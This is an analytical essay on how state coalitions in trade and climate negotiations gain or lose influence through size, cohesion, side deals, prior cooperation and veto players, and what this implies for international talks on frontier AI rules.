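In the 1980s the United States wanted GATT to require strong protection of intellectual property everywhere. Ten developing countries, known as the G-10, resisted: Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, India, Nicaragua, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Yugoslavia. They argued that the subject belonged in the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada, known as the Quad, opposed them and by 1990 had secured a text close to the American proposal. That text became the TRIPS Agreement, which sets minimum standards of intellectual property protection for WTO members.

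Ten countries thus lost to four, even though the ten were defending existing rules in a forum that worked by consensus, where any one of them could in theory have refused. But the United States could punish refusal outside the negotiations. It imposed trade sanctions on Brazil over pharmaceutical patents in 1988 and targeted India in 1989. Many developing countries were also in a debt crisis. The ten had different interests in other parts of the round, such as textiles, and India and Argentina gradually moved away from Brazil's position.

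The second fight took place in November 2001 at the WTO's conference in Doha. The Public Health Coalition brought together the African Group and 19 other developing countries, including Brazil, Cuba, India and Peru from the old G-10. They wanted to make or import cheap medicines for people with HIV. The resulting declaration affirmed that every WTO member may grant compulsory licences and choose the grounds for doing so. These licences allow a company to make a drug without the patent holder's consent.

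The winning Public Health Coalition was much larger than the G-10, which fits the statistical result, but nearly everything else had changed too. The G-10 had raised technical objections to adding a new subject to the agenda, and it was bargaining over several subjects at once. The Public Health Coalition asked governments to put the lives of HIV patients above drug companies' profits, a message that was easy to understand and awkward to oppose.

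Events outside the WTO also helped. After the anthrax attacks in the United States in autumn 2001, the US government said it would license generic production of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin unless Bayer, the patent holder, cut its price. This left it in a poor position to tell others they could not do the same. The WTO's previous conference, in Seattle in 1999, had been widely regarded as a fiasco.

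Cepaluni and colleagues conclude that a convincing message holds a coalition together and attracts supporters, and that the resulting size brings success. The two cases fit another explanation equally well: a good argument and a weakened opponent may produce both a large coalition and a victory, with the number of members contributing little. Testing which explanation is right would require a large bloc with a poor message, or a small bloc with a good one, facing the same opponent at the same time.

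The small, powerful Quad also won deeper changes than the large Public Health Coalition. The Quad obtained new obligations that required many countries to change their laws. The coalition softened those rules by obtaining a favourable reading of the agreement, but its members were still bound by the agreement, whose standards remained close to those of developed countries.

### Who joins trade coalitions

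Market power might also account for some of the statistical effect of size. In the doctoral thesis *Determinantes do sucesso e fracasso das coalizões internacionais*, Cepaluni (2010) set out to explain the success of coalitions by their members' combined GDP and openness to trade. The 2012 article dropped both variables because 31 cases are too few to separate many influences, so it can't show whether a coalition of twenty small economies does better than one of five large ones.

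*United we stand and divided we fall* (Cepaluni and Fernandes, 2022) examines which countries join GATT and WTO coalitions. It finds that participation rises steadily with the size of a country's economy, although many scholars had described coalitions as a weapon of the weak. Countries more open to trade also join more often, while democracies join no more often than dictatorships. If large economies are the most frequent members, a coalition with many members is also likely to have substantial economic weight, and a study that counts only members will attribute the effects of both to the number of members.

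They attribute this to cost. A government needs staff to follow the talks, agree on positions with its partners and keep negotiating when the result is uncertain. Large economies can afford this and have interests in more areas of trade. Some small economies would benefit from a coalition but can't pay for their part in it.

*Relatório de análise estatística sobre o projeto* (Ferrari, Damiani and Trecenti, 2012), an earlier statistical report for the same line of research, covers 146 GATT and WTO members between 1960 and 2006. Countries entered a coalition in fewer than 15% of cases, counting each country in each year as a separate case. Countries with a higher GDP were again more likely to join. The data record when a country enters a coalition but not how long it stays, so a country that stays in one bloc for twenty years appears less active than one that joins several and leaves.

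A forum's rules can make it easier or harder for states to work in coalitions. *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (2007) argues that the WTO may have to adapt its law and practice to make coalitions easier if it is to avoid further marginalising many of its poorer members. The same problem could arise in AI talks, where a small foreign ministry may have nobody who can judge a proposal on model testing. A shared technical office might help a bloc of such states more than ten additional members would.

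### When bigger should be better for AI

Cepaluni and colleagues warn against applying their findings to other institutions, whose rules encourage different behaviour. The case for large blocs should apply best to AI talks that, like those at the WTO, are decided by consensus among states with enough other business with one another that isolation hurts. Negotiations over a worldwide AI declaration at a summit or the United Nations come close. A bloc of sixty states that wants a sentence on independent testing can make it embarrassing for a few others to strike it out.

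A bloc's size is less likely to move the states that matter most. The United States and China host most frontier developers, and either can probably withstand being isolated on a declaration. The G-10 could not sustain its refusal because the United States had a way to punish it. Most states that now want stricter AI rules have no comparable leverage over Washington or Beijing, though a bloc that included major suppliers of chip-making equipment might. The Doha case suggests that a bloc could instead ask a powerful state for something it has already accepted at home.

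Under consensus, adding members may also make the whole agreement shallower. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* explores this trade-off. It would be compatible with the finding on blocs, because a bloc may gain influence by growing from 20 to 60 members within a forum of 190, even if a forum of 30 would have reached a deeper agreement. So even if advocates of small coalitions on AI are right that a smaller forum would agree on more, a larger bloc may still have more influence within a given forum.

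Under majority voting, adding members helps a bloc win only until it has enough votes to pass a resolution. In the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members, that means a majority, or two-thirds on important questions. Members beyond that number add legitimacy but aren't needed to win the vote. The Assembly's resolutions on subjects like trade, climate and AI don't bind states, so a bloc could win every vote and still fail to change what an AI developer does. If a future AI body gave states votes in proportion to their computing power, two states could outvote the rest, and the number of members in a bloc would hardly matter.

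The bloc result does not apply when states simply sign up to an agreement among themselves, because there is no vote to win and nobody to isolate. The share of the activity that the signatories cover matters instead. Chochua and Iodice (2026) give an example from trade. In 2016 a group of WTO members began to abolish tariffs on a further set of information technology products, which made up roughly 12% of world trade in goods. Access to the participating markets rose by 4–6%, and nearly half of this increase came from the wider effects of many countries opening their markets together. Those effects became positive once the participants covered about two-thirds of world imports of the products, below the 80% that negotiators commonly assume to be necessary.

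Counting by share of the activity also works for AI agreements, but the two-thirds figure can't be applied to them. A tariff cut benefits traders even if some countries stay out, whereas a single developer outside an AI agreement might cause the harm that the others gave up profits to prevent.

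## How cohesion helps a bloc and when it backfires

A large bloc has little influence if its members don't act together. Cepaluni and colleagues measured each trade coalition's initial size, but not how firmly its members kept to the common position. The G-10 lost its fight over patents partly because India and Argentina drifted away from Brazil.

Patel (2007), in *New Faces in the Green Room*, notes that several groups at the WTO exist mainly to exchange information, while others, such as the African Group, meet regularly to settle a joint position. But Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd (2011), in *Developing Country Coalitions in the WTO*, point out that most coalitions do not bind their members to what a representative has agreed.

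### Measuring cohesion

One way to measure cohesion is by how alike the members are before talks begin. *Bargaining coalitions in the WTO agricultural negotiations* sorts countries into clusters by their economic conditions and policies, and finds that these clusters match the coalitions that formed well. A country that belongs to a coalition but resembles a different cluster may defect, since it has less reason to commit to the coalition's position.

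Another measure is how often members speak as a group. Researchers can compare the number of documents a bloc submits in its own name with the number its members submit separately. They can also count how often members contradict one another in open sessions. Both counts need careful interpretation. For example, a member that submits its own paper may be repeating the group's view.

Neither measure shows what members will do once they have much to lose by refusing a deal. A common position is a compromise, and each member gives up more the further it lies from what that member wants, so members with similar interests give up less. Discipline is the willingness to keep to the compromise while someone is offering a reward for abandoning it, so it becomes visible only late in a negotiation. A disciplined group with mixed interests can outlast a group of similar members that lacks discipline.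 The Like Minded Group broke up at the WTO's Doha conference in 2001, whereas a coalition of farm exporters and protectionist food importers held together at Cancún two years later.

### How side deals split a bloc

A bloc begins by agreeing on a mandate, which sets out what its negotiators will demand and, ideally, the least they may accept. Many blocs agree on their demands but not on that minimum. *Bargaining Together in Cancun* (Narlikar and Tussie, 2003) cites delegates and officials who said that developing countries find it hard enough to agree on one position, let alone a fallback.

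The bloc's opponents then judge whether it is easier to meet its demands or to win over a few of its members. They can offer one country better market access, threaten another, spread rumours of division, or call a minister who is less committed than the country's delegate. The bloc may keep all its demands, drop some together in exchange for concessions, or split.

Suppose that each member gains 30 if the bloc holds out and wins. A member that is still refusing after the others have given in loses 20, because it has angered a powerful partner for nothing. If a member thinks the others will hold with probability p, staying is worth

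30p − 20(1 − p) = 50p − 20

and the member will accept any side deal worth more than that.

| Chance that the others hold | Value of staying |
|---|---|
| 90% | 25 |
| 60% | 10 |
| 40% | 0 |

An opponent has to make a large offer to win the first defection, but that defection makes the remaining members less confident, so they will accept smaller offers. Members whose confidence falls below 40% would leave without any offer. Narlikar and Tussie call this a dominoes effect. It also explains the rumours, because an opponent that can lower a member's confidence from 90% to 60% can then secure a side deal with less than half the original offer.

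Size also affects discipline in this example. If the opponent offers everyone 10, a member stays only if it thinks the bloc has more than a 60% chance of holding. In a bloc of four that fails as soon as one member leaves, each of the other three must be about 84% reliable. In a bloc of ten with the same rule, the other nine must each be about 94% reliable, but if the bloc can lose one member and still hold, 85% is enough. A small bloc is therefore easier to hold together only if the larger one cannot lose a member. These figures assume members decide independently, so they understate the risk that one departure triggers others.

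Members may leave a bloc to free-ride as well as out of fear of isolation. If the bloc's gains would go to everyone and its leaders will hold out anyway, a small member can accept a side deal and still share in them. Narlikar and Tussie see this as a particular risk for blocs with a strong leader.

Some countries might join a bloc to be bought off, but *Developing Country Coalitions in the WTO Doha Round* (Ismail, 2011) reports Amrita Narlikar's objections to this as a general explanation for why countries join. She argues that countries would not cooperate if they all knew the others had this motive, that opponents would not take the bloc seriously, and that repeated defections would destroy its credibility. She instead compares coalitions to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by working together but may settle for a hare if they doubt one another.

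Her remedies include putting every member's concerns on the agenda and having larger members compensate smaller ones, for instance with better access to their markets. In the example, promising a member another 15 if the bloc wins would raise the value of staying from 10 to 19 if that member thinks there is a 60% chance the others will hold. The promise adds no value for a member that is sure the others will give in.

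In frontier AI talks, a side deal might provide advanced chips or early access to a restricted model. Both are valuable to a mid-sized state, and a powerful government or company can offer them to one state at a time.

### The Like Minded Group at Doha

By the Doha conference in November 2001, the Like Minded Group had grown to 14 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and Pakistan. Its main demand concerned "implementation", meaning the problems developing countries had with existing trade agreements. It also wanted to reform the trading system, and it opposed talks on four new subjects: investment, competition policy, government procurement and customs procedures.

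*The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition* (Narlikar and Odell, 2006) follows the Like Minded Group from 1998 to the end of the conference. A coalition using a distributive strategy seeks gains from the other side without creating new ones to share. The group used a strict version, making detailed proposals that would have shifted value from rich countries to poor ones and denying the rich countries any gain until they had granted its demands.

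The group achieved little in three years of organised, professional work. Narlikar and Odell judge that by the time of the conference it had suffered a major loss and made fairly small gains, especially on its leading issue. It had also helped delay what it saw as another serious loss. The final declaration and a separate decision addressed its complaints about implementation, but much of their content was promises. The conference launched a new trade round, although developing countries had wanted to correct the imbalances of the previous one first. Two years later, governments had still not agreed to start negotiating on the four disputed new subjects.

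The group's unity broke down during the final bargaining, probably in part because of its own strategy. The rich countries would have had to concede a lot to satisfy the whole group and would have received nothing in return, so they could give up less by making separate offers to its members. Members also had reason to expect that India would keep fighting without them.

Weak states still have reasons to bargain this way. *Developing State Coalition-Building* (Steiner, 2021) draws on Narlikar's finding that many developing countries choose distributive strategies because of their capability gap with developed states. A country with a small market has few concessions that would matter to a country with a large one, and offering them early could leave it with nothing to trade later.

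The Public Health Coalition gained more at the same conference with a mixed strategy, which combined demands with some willingness to make concessions. The shared date and forum make this a useful comparison, but the health coalition also had a stronger message and a weakened opponent. Narlikar and Odell offer their single case as a source of ideas to test elsewhere, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to strategy.

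Three months after Doha, Mehta defended India's approach in a newspaper column, *Coalitions in Trade Have Their Own Algebra* (2002). He argued that India got a far better result by bargaining with other developing countries than it could have achieved in any other way. His view is compatible with Narlikar and Odell's, since a bloc may gain less than other blocs but still more than its leader would have gained alone.

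### The Cairns Group and the deal at Blair House

Opponents don't always need to split a bloc. The Cairns Group of agricultural exporters had a simpler basis for unity than the Like Minded Group, because farm trade mattered greatly to nearly all its members. It included rich countries such as Australia and Canada as well as developing ones. It based its position on research and mediated between the United States and the European Community, with unusually strong American support.

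The Cairns Group's role as a mediator depended on the United States and the European Community needing help to settle their differences, so their Blair House deal of 1992 weakened the group however united its members were. According to Narlikar and Tussie, the group had also pursued an unrealistic aim of full free trade in farm products. Because its members firmly agreed on that aim, the two powers had little reason to include the group in a more modest bargain.

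Developing countries remembered this, and in May 2003 delegates told Narlikar and Tussie that they feared the Americans and Europeans would do the same again. That August, the Americans and Europeans published a joint text on agriculture. Until then, Cairns Group members had hoped for American support, and countries that wanted to protect their farmers had hoped for European support. Having lost that hope, members of both camps joined the coalition that stayed together at Cancún. A deal between large powers can therefore make one bloc irrelevant and give another a reason to form.

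Middle powers that want limits on frontier AI face the same danger. If they rely on Washington to press their case, a bargain between the United States and China could leave nobody needing their common position, however well they had prepared it.

### What held the small island states together

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) has lasted much longer. It grew from 24 members at its founding in 1990 to 39 by 2011. Its members together account for less than 1% of the world's territory, population, economic output or greenhouse gas emissions. Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012), in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, asked whether the alliance had become less cohesive as the UN climate agenda grew. They coded 176 written submissions by the alliance and its members since 1995, compared delegations, interviewed negotiators and analysed published summaries of the talks.

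The table shows what share of the references to mitigation (reducing emissions) and adaptation (coping with the effects of climate change) in those submissions came from the alliance as a group.

| Period | Mitigation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 71% | 89% |
| 2001–2005 | 72% | 64% |
| 2006–2011 | 19% | 43% |

Between the second and third periods, the number of members that submitted their own views rose from 4 to 23 on mitigation and from 7 to 19 on adaptation.

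The members' submissions were largely consistent with the alliance's position, although these figures suggest that the alliance was breaking up. The alliance wanted developed countries to cut their emissions by at least 40% by 2020, and most members' own papers repeated this. The Maldives asked for 45%. Some members used their papers to try out ideas that the alliance later adopted. Tuvalu, for example, proposed applying an existing levy, which paid for adaptation, to more of the carbon market. A Samoan negotiator said that giving Tuvalu space helped because people would listen more to Tuvalu than to Samoa.

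The members did disagree about forests. Several, including Papua New Guinea and Guyana, wanted to earn tradable carbon credits by protecting their large tropical forests. Tuvalu, a country of low-lying atolls, opposed the use of such credits. At a meeting in Bonn in August 2009, Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu openly disagreed on related rules. The alliance never made its own submission on the proposed system of payments for avoiding deforestation.

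The Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 was a harder test of the alliance's cohesion. Some members associated themselves with it, and one delegate said that others may have felt "some betrayal". In 2010 Barbados, Belize, the Maldives, the Marshall Islands and Singapore wanted to use parts of the accord in later negotiations, while Cuba and Tuvalu rejected it. The alliance still returned to its shared goals.

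Betzold and colleagues conclude that the Alliance of Small Island States remained tightly coordinated. This is convincing for emissions and adaptation, but its members had no common position on forests. Leaving forests to individual members may have helped keep the alliance together. It also let Papua New Guinea work with Costa Rica, a non-member, to put deforestation on the UN agenda in 2005. The study relies mostly on public statements and open sessions, so it can't show what pressure members faced in private.

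The alliance's unity brought it recognition and influence over the agenda. It won small island states a seat on the bureau of the climate convention, alongside those of the five UN regional groups. *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight* (Wilkinson and Gmeiner, 2025) credits the alliance with helping to shape the 1.5°C target behind the Paris Agreement, although the alliance has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter. It has been less successful at getting others to cut their emissions. At the Durban conference in 2011, it achieved many of its aims on adaptation, finance and technology, but the promised emission cuts fell well short of what it wanted. Its members' low scores at Cancún in 2010 fit this pattern.

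A coalition's survival is weak evidence of its cohesion. *Fragmentation in the climate change negotiations* finds that climate coalitions tend to persist once states have created them, and that most developing countries belong to several. Overlapping memberships may help blocs support one another, or they may overstretch small delegations. Klöck, Castro and colleagues (2020), who edited the book containing that chapter, conclude in their introduction that researchers still poorly understand how coalitions form, last and become effective.

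### A single voice and the room to concede

The European Union binds its members more tightly than any of these blocs. Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd do not count it as a coalition in the usual sense, because its members have formally made it their negotiator at the WTO. A member state can still object while the Union is settling its position, but other governments cannot simply sign a separate trade agreement with that state. This removes much of the danger from side deals, though an outsider can still lobby one member to weaken the common position.

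A bloc that negotiates as one may also be inflexible. If every member has a say in the mandate, the negotiator may have to go back to all of them before making a concession. Blocs that combine many issues have a similar problem, since each demand matters to at least one member, and dropping it gives that member a reason to leave.

A negotiator who cannot concede is more believable when refusing. Suppose that five members of a union would accept cuts in farm subsidies of up to 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The negotiator can offer at most 10% if all five must approve the mandate, but up to 30% if a majority is enough. An outside power that prefers any cut to none will have to settle for 10% under unanimity, but could hold out for 30% under majority rule. If it considers a cut below 20% not worth signing, however, unanimity prevents a 20% cut that four of the five members would have accepted.

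The rule has the opposite effect when the union wants others to change. The union's most reluctant member can weaken the demand before talks begin, and outsiders who are happy with the status quo have no reason to strengthen it. Unity on a narrow mandate therefore helps a bloc more when it is defending the status quo than when it is trying to change it.

The European Union's wealth and moderate position may explain its high score at Cancún in 2010, so it's unclear from the score how much speaking with a single voice helped.

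The NAMA-11, a group of developing countries formed in 2005 to negotiate over industrial tariffs, shows how a firm mandate can protect a bloc without bringing it many gains. At the WTO's Hong Kong conference that year, the group prevented an early agreement on tariff cuts and secured a link between those cuts and progress on agriculture. In June 2006 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Australia insisted that the group accept a formula that would have left no tariff above 15% and cut a 30% tariff, for example, to 10%. The Brazilian and Indian ministers refused and reported back to the group, which asked for a gentler formula. A month later the WTO suspended the round of talks.

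Ismail considers the NAMA-11 a successful coalition because it consulted all its members, protected their different interests and remained willing to negotiate. He headed the delegation of South Africa, the group's coordinator, so he was judging his own side's work. By his account, the group made no significant gains on industrial tariffs in Hong Kong. It had shown that it could refuse a deal, which was valuable as long as its members preferred no deal to the one on offer.

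Narlikar and Tussie suggest that a bloc could avoid this choice by changing its approach during the talks. It would start with high demands and show that side deals cannot split it, then offer concessions as a group in return for something its opponents can give. This requires members to agree in advance on a fallback position, which many blocs leave out of their mandates.

Some evidence suggests that bargaining style affects the outcome of negotiations. Wagner (1999), in *Negotiations in the UN Commission on Sustainable Development*, gathered data at four of the commission's sessions between 1994 and 1998. She tested whether coalition type affected how states negotiated, and whether how they negotiated affected the result. Negotiation theorists expect states that merely move towards each other to reach a compromise. They expect states that treat the disagreement as a shared problem to find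 a solution that combines their positions, which the theorists regard as better. Wagner found support for this link between style and outcome, but her abstract reports no corresponding result for coalition type.

Weiler, by contrast, found that tactics made little difference at Cancún in 2010. But he measured each country's success, whereas Wagner looked at whether the text combined what different sides wanted. A cooperative approach could improve an agreement for everyone without bringing any state closer to its opening demand.

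Most states that want limits on frontier AI would gain little from threatening to reject a deal. If the talks fail, developers carry on as before, and a government that opposes limits gets what it wanted. A bloc of these states would gain more from a mandate that sets out what its negotiators may trade. For example, its members might ask for independent testing of new models, inspections of data centres and reports of serious accidents, but agree beforehand to give up the inspections if they get the testing. An opponent could then strike that bargain with the whole bloc instead of looking for a member to win over with a side deal.

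## Whether having cooperated before makes the difference

To agree on a fallback position, members of a bloc have to tell one another what they would give up. Governments do this more readily with partners they know. Earlier cooperation could help a coalition in at least four ways.

- Members know one another's limits. A negotiator who has seen a partner's parliament reject a deal won't build the next one around the same concession.
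- They have working routines, such as regular meetings and officials who know whom to call.
- They have a reputation to protect. A state that expects to need the same partners for years loses more by taking a side deal.
- They may share institutions for checking compliance, such as an inspectorate or a laboratory whose results they all accept.

Knowledge, routines and reputation can help any coalition. Shared inspections matter mainly to a coalition of signatories, because a bargaining bloc has no commitments to check.

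### The G20 at Cancún

The coalition of farm exporters and food importers that held together at the Cancún trade conference in September 2003 called itself the G20, and later the G22, but is unrelated to the G20 of major economies. Brazil, India and South Africa had signed a declaration in Brasília that June. After the United States and the European Union published their joint text on agriculture on 13 August, Brazil and India drafted a reply, and 20 countries signed the resulting proposal of 2 September. Egypt and Kenya then joined. The group demanded deeper cuts in rich countries' farm subsidies and better access to their markets, and offered very little in return.

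Narlikar and Tussie describe the group as the product of almost two decades of learning. In the 1980s the G-10, which resisted the American proposal on patents, also tried to keep trade in services out of GATT and refused even to discuss its draft with other developing countries. Twenty of those countries studied services together, then worked with nine developed countries to write the draft that became the basis for launching the Uruguay Round. Diplomats called this the Café au Lait coalition because Colombia and Switzerland led it.

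Developing countries then turned to single-issue coalitions, which often included rich countries. Most of these were short-lived and had little influence, since a country would leave when a subject it cared about more came up. By 2003 developing countries had combined the two approaches. They did careful research on one main issue, as the Café au Lait coalition had, but also relied on the older blocs' sense that developing countries had the same problems.

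The G20 applied these lessons to its main internal conflict. Brazil and Argentina wanted to export more food, while India wanted to protect its many small farmers. The group proposed a mixed formula for cutting tariffs and exempted developing countries from some of the obligations it demanded of rich ones. It also supported a separate alliance that wanted special protection for certain crops. The United States reportedly offered some Central American members tariff quotas and threatened to slow regional integration. But Brazil, China and India showed no sign of splitting, so smaller members had less reason to fear isolation.

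The G20 won no agreement on agriculture. The conference collapsed on its last day over the four new subjects that the Like Minded Group had opposed at Doha. Botswana, speaking for African states, would not accept talks on any of the four, and South Korea insisted on all of them. The ministers never reached the final bargaining on agriculture, so the G20 did not face quite the same test that had broken the Like Minded Group. Narlikar and Tussie think the talks would probably have failed over agriculture anyway. They credit the G20 with making its members' consent harder to win, but they don't call it an outright success.

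The case is weaker evidence that earlier cooperation helps than the two decades of learning suggest. The G20 was about a month old when it held together, whereas the Like Minded Group had split after three years of organised work. Eleven of the G20's 22 members also belonged to the Cairns Group, and six had been in the G-10. But China, one of the three countries that held the group together, had joined the WTO less than two years earlier. The members seem to have learned mostly how coalitions fail. States can learn that with other partners or by watching other coalitions, so members of a new coalition on frontier AI could learn it without having worked together before.

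### Do groups align their members, or do similar states join them?

States tend to choose partners that already want similar things. Suppose that pairs of states with similar interests reach a demanding agreement 60% of the time and other pairs 20% of the time, whatever their history. If 80% of pairs that have cooperated before have similar interests, but only 30% of the rest do, experienced pairs will succeed 52% of the time and inexperienced ones 32%. Experience appears to add 20 percentage points, even though it has no effect in this example. The same problem would affect any comparison involving US-led groups on AI, many of whose members already had close ties with Washington, or developers that had made pledges together before.

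In *Institutional Roots of International Alliances*, Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen studied whether members of the same group take similar positions in the UN climate talks. They collected 959 speeches that 169 countries gave at the annual conferences from 2010 to 2016. They used a program to convert each country's combined speeches into a list of numbers, so that texts using words in similar contexts received similar lists. They then compared every pair of countries, accounting for differences in climate risk, wealth, language and UN voting, as well as for distance and security treaties.

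The table shows how much more alike two countries' speeches were if both belonged to one of these groups.

| Group | Difference in similarity (standard deviations) | Statistically significant at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| AILAC (six Latin American countries) | +1.08 | Yes |
| Environmental Integrity Group (including Switzerland, Mexico and South Korea) | +0.93 | No |
| BASIC (Brazil, South Africa, India and China) | +0.68 | Yes |
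| Least developed countries | +0.39 | Yes |
| OPEC (oil exporters) | +0.02 | No |
| Alliance of Small Island States | −0.02 | No |

Genovese and colleagues conclude that groups whose members have similar economies give more similar speeches. Shared language may explain part of the high similarity within AILAC, whose members all speak Spanish, though another largely Spanish-speaking group showed no such similarity. Similarity in speeches is also different from cohesion in bargaining, since two countries can discuss the same topic and want opposite things. Countries that work closely together can also give different speeches. The small island states coordinated their formal submissions closely, but Singapore never used the word "vulnerable" in its speeches, while Tuvalu mentioned vulnerability 12 times.

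These results can't establish that joining a group brings its members' positions closer together. Genovese and colleagues write that countries join groups primarily because of interests they already have. They also found that the speeches changed little over the seven years, although several groups formed from 2010 onwards. If joining a group had brought its members much closer together, their speeches should have changed. The stability suggests instead that states joined groups whose members already held similar positions, but combining all seven years into one text per country could hide smaller shifts.

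A better test would choose at random which states work together. Suppose a UN body fills the seats on a technical committee by drawing lots among the states that apply. Researchers record every applicant's positions before the draw. Some years later, they compare the committee's members with the applicants that missed out. They check how close the positions within each group have become, whether the states stay united when someone offers a side deal, and what they obtain. Apart from chance differences, any gap between the two groups would come from having served together.

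The 1992 UN climate convention divided countries in a way roughly comparable to assigning partners at random, which governments seldom do. Its Annex I lists the developed countries that were to take the lead in cutting emissions. Countries on and off the list overlap in wealth. In 2007, income per person was about $6,800 in Ukraine, which is on the list, and $78,900 in Qatar, which is not.

In *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations*, Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012) used this overlap to separate the effect of the list from that of earlier similarity. They coded reports of about 90 days of talks between December 2007 and December 2009, counting how often each participant openly supported statements by nine other prominent countries and blocs. They accounted for characteristics such as income, emissions and vulnerability to climate change, using those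 that best fitted each case.

Countries on the list were more likely to support one another and less likely to support countries outside it. The difference was statistically significant for seven of the nine parties, all except the United States and Saudi Arabia. Countries on the list supported a share of Russia's statements about four percentage points higher than other countries did. Castro and colleagues also matched listed countries with similar unlisted ones, and concluded that the list had widened the divide between rich and developing countries.

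This is better evidence that a grouping can change how states behave. But the researchers measured most characteristics in 2007, so countries that looked alike by then may have held different views when the list was drawn up. Countries on the list also had duties, so those outside it shared an interest in staying exempt. Castro and colleagues could not tell whether states supported one another because of that interest or because they had become used to working together.

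The effect also made a wider agreement harder to reach. When Argentina and Kazakhstan proposed to take on emission targets in 1998, other developing countries stopped them, fearing they would have to accept targets next. An AI agreement that permanently exempts states without frontier developers could create a similar bloc, with a reason to oppose any member that later offers to do more.

### Several failures before a lasting agreement

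Even an agreement that achieves little might lead to a better one. In *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, Karp and Sakamoto (2018) modelled countries that play the participation game repeatedly. At the start of each period, the countries can keep their existing agreement. If anyone objects, it lapses and they negotiate a new one without knowing who will join. A negotiation can produce a small coalition, which its members abandon at the next opportunity, or a large one, which they keep.

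This model covers the earlier example of ten parties, in which a party that exercises restraint loses 100 and every party gains 35. In a single round, only three parties join. With repeated rounds, all ten can join and stay, as long as each values a gain in the next round at more than 65% of the same gain now.

Suppose the parties value the next period's payoff at 90% of this period's. A member of the full agreement gets 250 in every period. If it left, it would get 315 for one period, and then the other nine would reopen negotiations. A party gains by leaving if each new round has more than a 70% chance of restoring the full agreement. If the chance is below 29%, the remaining nine would rather keep the 215 that each still gets than risk a new round, so the party that left could free-ride indefinitely. The full agreement therefore lasts only if the parties put the chance of success between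 29% and 70%. Karp and Sakamoto call this belief "sober optimism", because the parties think success is possible but don't count on it. With a 50% chance, they would go through one failed round on average before succeeding.

Karp and Sakamoto see a similar pattern in the climate talks, where the American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol helped bring about the negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement. Writing in 2018, they were unsure whether that agreement would last or be effective.

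In the model, a strong agreement can follow a run of weak ones. This doesn't show that having cooperated before helps, because the parties learn nothing from a failed round and build no trust. They succeed later because they try again. Karp and Sakamoto assume that past coalitions have no effect on what countries expect next, partly because they think the effect could be positive or negative. They also assume that countries are identical and can form only one coalition at a time.

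For frontier AI, the most important assumption is that another round is always possible. Suppose there is a 30% chance in each period that one party gains a lasting lead and makes any further agreement irrelevant. A party that valued the next period at 90% of the present would then value it at 63%, and the agreement among all ten parties would no longer hold.

### Alliances between rivals

Rivals with little reason to trust one another have sometimes cooperated closely in wartime. *The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses such alliances to defend the halt to AI development that MIRI's technical governance team has proposed. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and Britain and the United States joined the Soviet Union against Germany. MIRI argues that the United States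 and China could also put their rivalry aside if they saw AI far beyond human ability as a threat at least as serious as the Nazis.

These cases show that a coalition can form without a record of friendly cooperation. They don't show how often a common threat is enough, because MIRI lists only alliances that formed. The Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in 1939 and became Britain's ally only after Germany invaded it in June 1941. If a government needs equally direct proof that AI is dangerous, it may get that proof too late to act.

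Both sides must also see the threat. MIRI describes a plausible world in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In Aarne and Petrie's model of two states in a race, that doubt may lead a state to cheat. In the earlier case, both states must put the risk of catastrophe above 17%. If one puts it at 50% and the other at 10%, the doubtful state expects 8% more from cheating than from complying, so it cheats. The worried state could offer concessions, but its own fear doesn't change what the other expects to gain by cheating.

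Allies facing an invading army share an enemy that neither of them controls, but with AI, either partner could build the dangerous system itself, hoping to control it and win the race. MIRI acknowledges that the AI threat may not be clear, external or possible to defeat, though it expects the danger to become clearer over time.

MIRI also notes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does, while its proposed halt might have to last for decades. Over that time, the habits and institutions that rivals lack at the start would matter more. Wartime allies can see one another's armies fighting, but a state would struggle to show its partner that it had stopped training a model without inspections. Fear might persuade two rivals to sign, but they would still have to build an inspection system that both trusted.

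## How veto players limit what can be agreed

A shared fear or long experience of working together will not produce an agreement if anyone whose consent is required would rather have none. *Veto Players*, by the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002), builds a theory of lawmaking around veto players, the actors whose consent is required for change. The winset is the set of proposals that every veto player prefers to the status quo. It tends to shrink as veto players become more numerous, stand further apart or become more cohesive internally. When it is small, no large change is possible. Tsebelis takes no view on whether that is good, since it depends on whether the status quo is worth keeping.

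### A worked example

Suppose states are negotiating over how strict the rules on frontier AI should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the existing rules stand at 1. Each state prefers proposals closer to its ideal level. A state that wants 4 will accept anything from 1 to 7, because nothing in that range is further from 4 than the existing rules are.

| Level a state wants | What it accepts |
|---|---|
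| 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | 1 to 7 |
| 5 | 1 to 9 |
| 6 or 8 | 1 to 10 |

Suppose the current rules are at 1 on a scale of strictness, and each state accepts any rule closer to its preferred level than 1 is. Three states that want 4, 6 and 8 can then agree on anything between 1 and 7. Adding a state that wants 5 changes nothing, because it accepts everything the other three can agree on, which Tsebelis calls absorption. Adding twenty more states with positions between 4 and 8 would also change nothing. But adding one state that wants 1.5 shrinks the range to between 1 and 2, and adding one that wants 1 or less rules out any tightening.

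A group of 24 could therefore be able to reach a strict agreement when a group of four could not. Which states join matters more than how many, and excluding states helps only if they are the reluctant ones. The distance between states' positions matters in this example only when it puts a state closer to the status quo. If the state that wants 8 wanted 10 instead, the range would still be 1 to 7.

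Where the agreement falls within the range depends on who makes the final proposal. With the original three states, the one that wants 8 could propose 7, while the one that wants 4 would propose 4. Once the state that wants 1.5 joins, neither of those two can get more than 2, so it hardly matters who makes the final proposal.

Vetoes also make an agreement hard to amend after states have made it. If the original three settle on 5, the state that wants 4 will block any tightening and the other two will block any loosening. But vetoes don't stop members from leaving, which is easier for a state under a treaty than for a citizen under a law.

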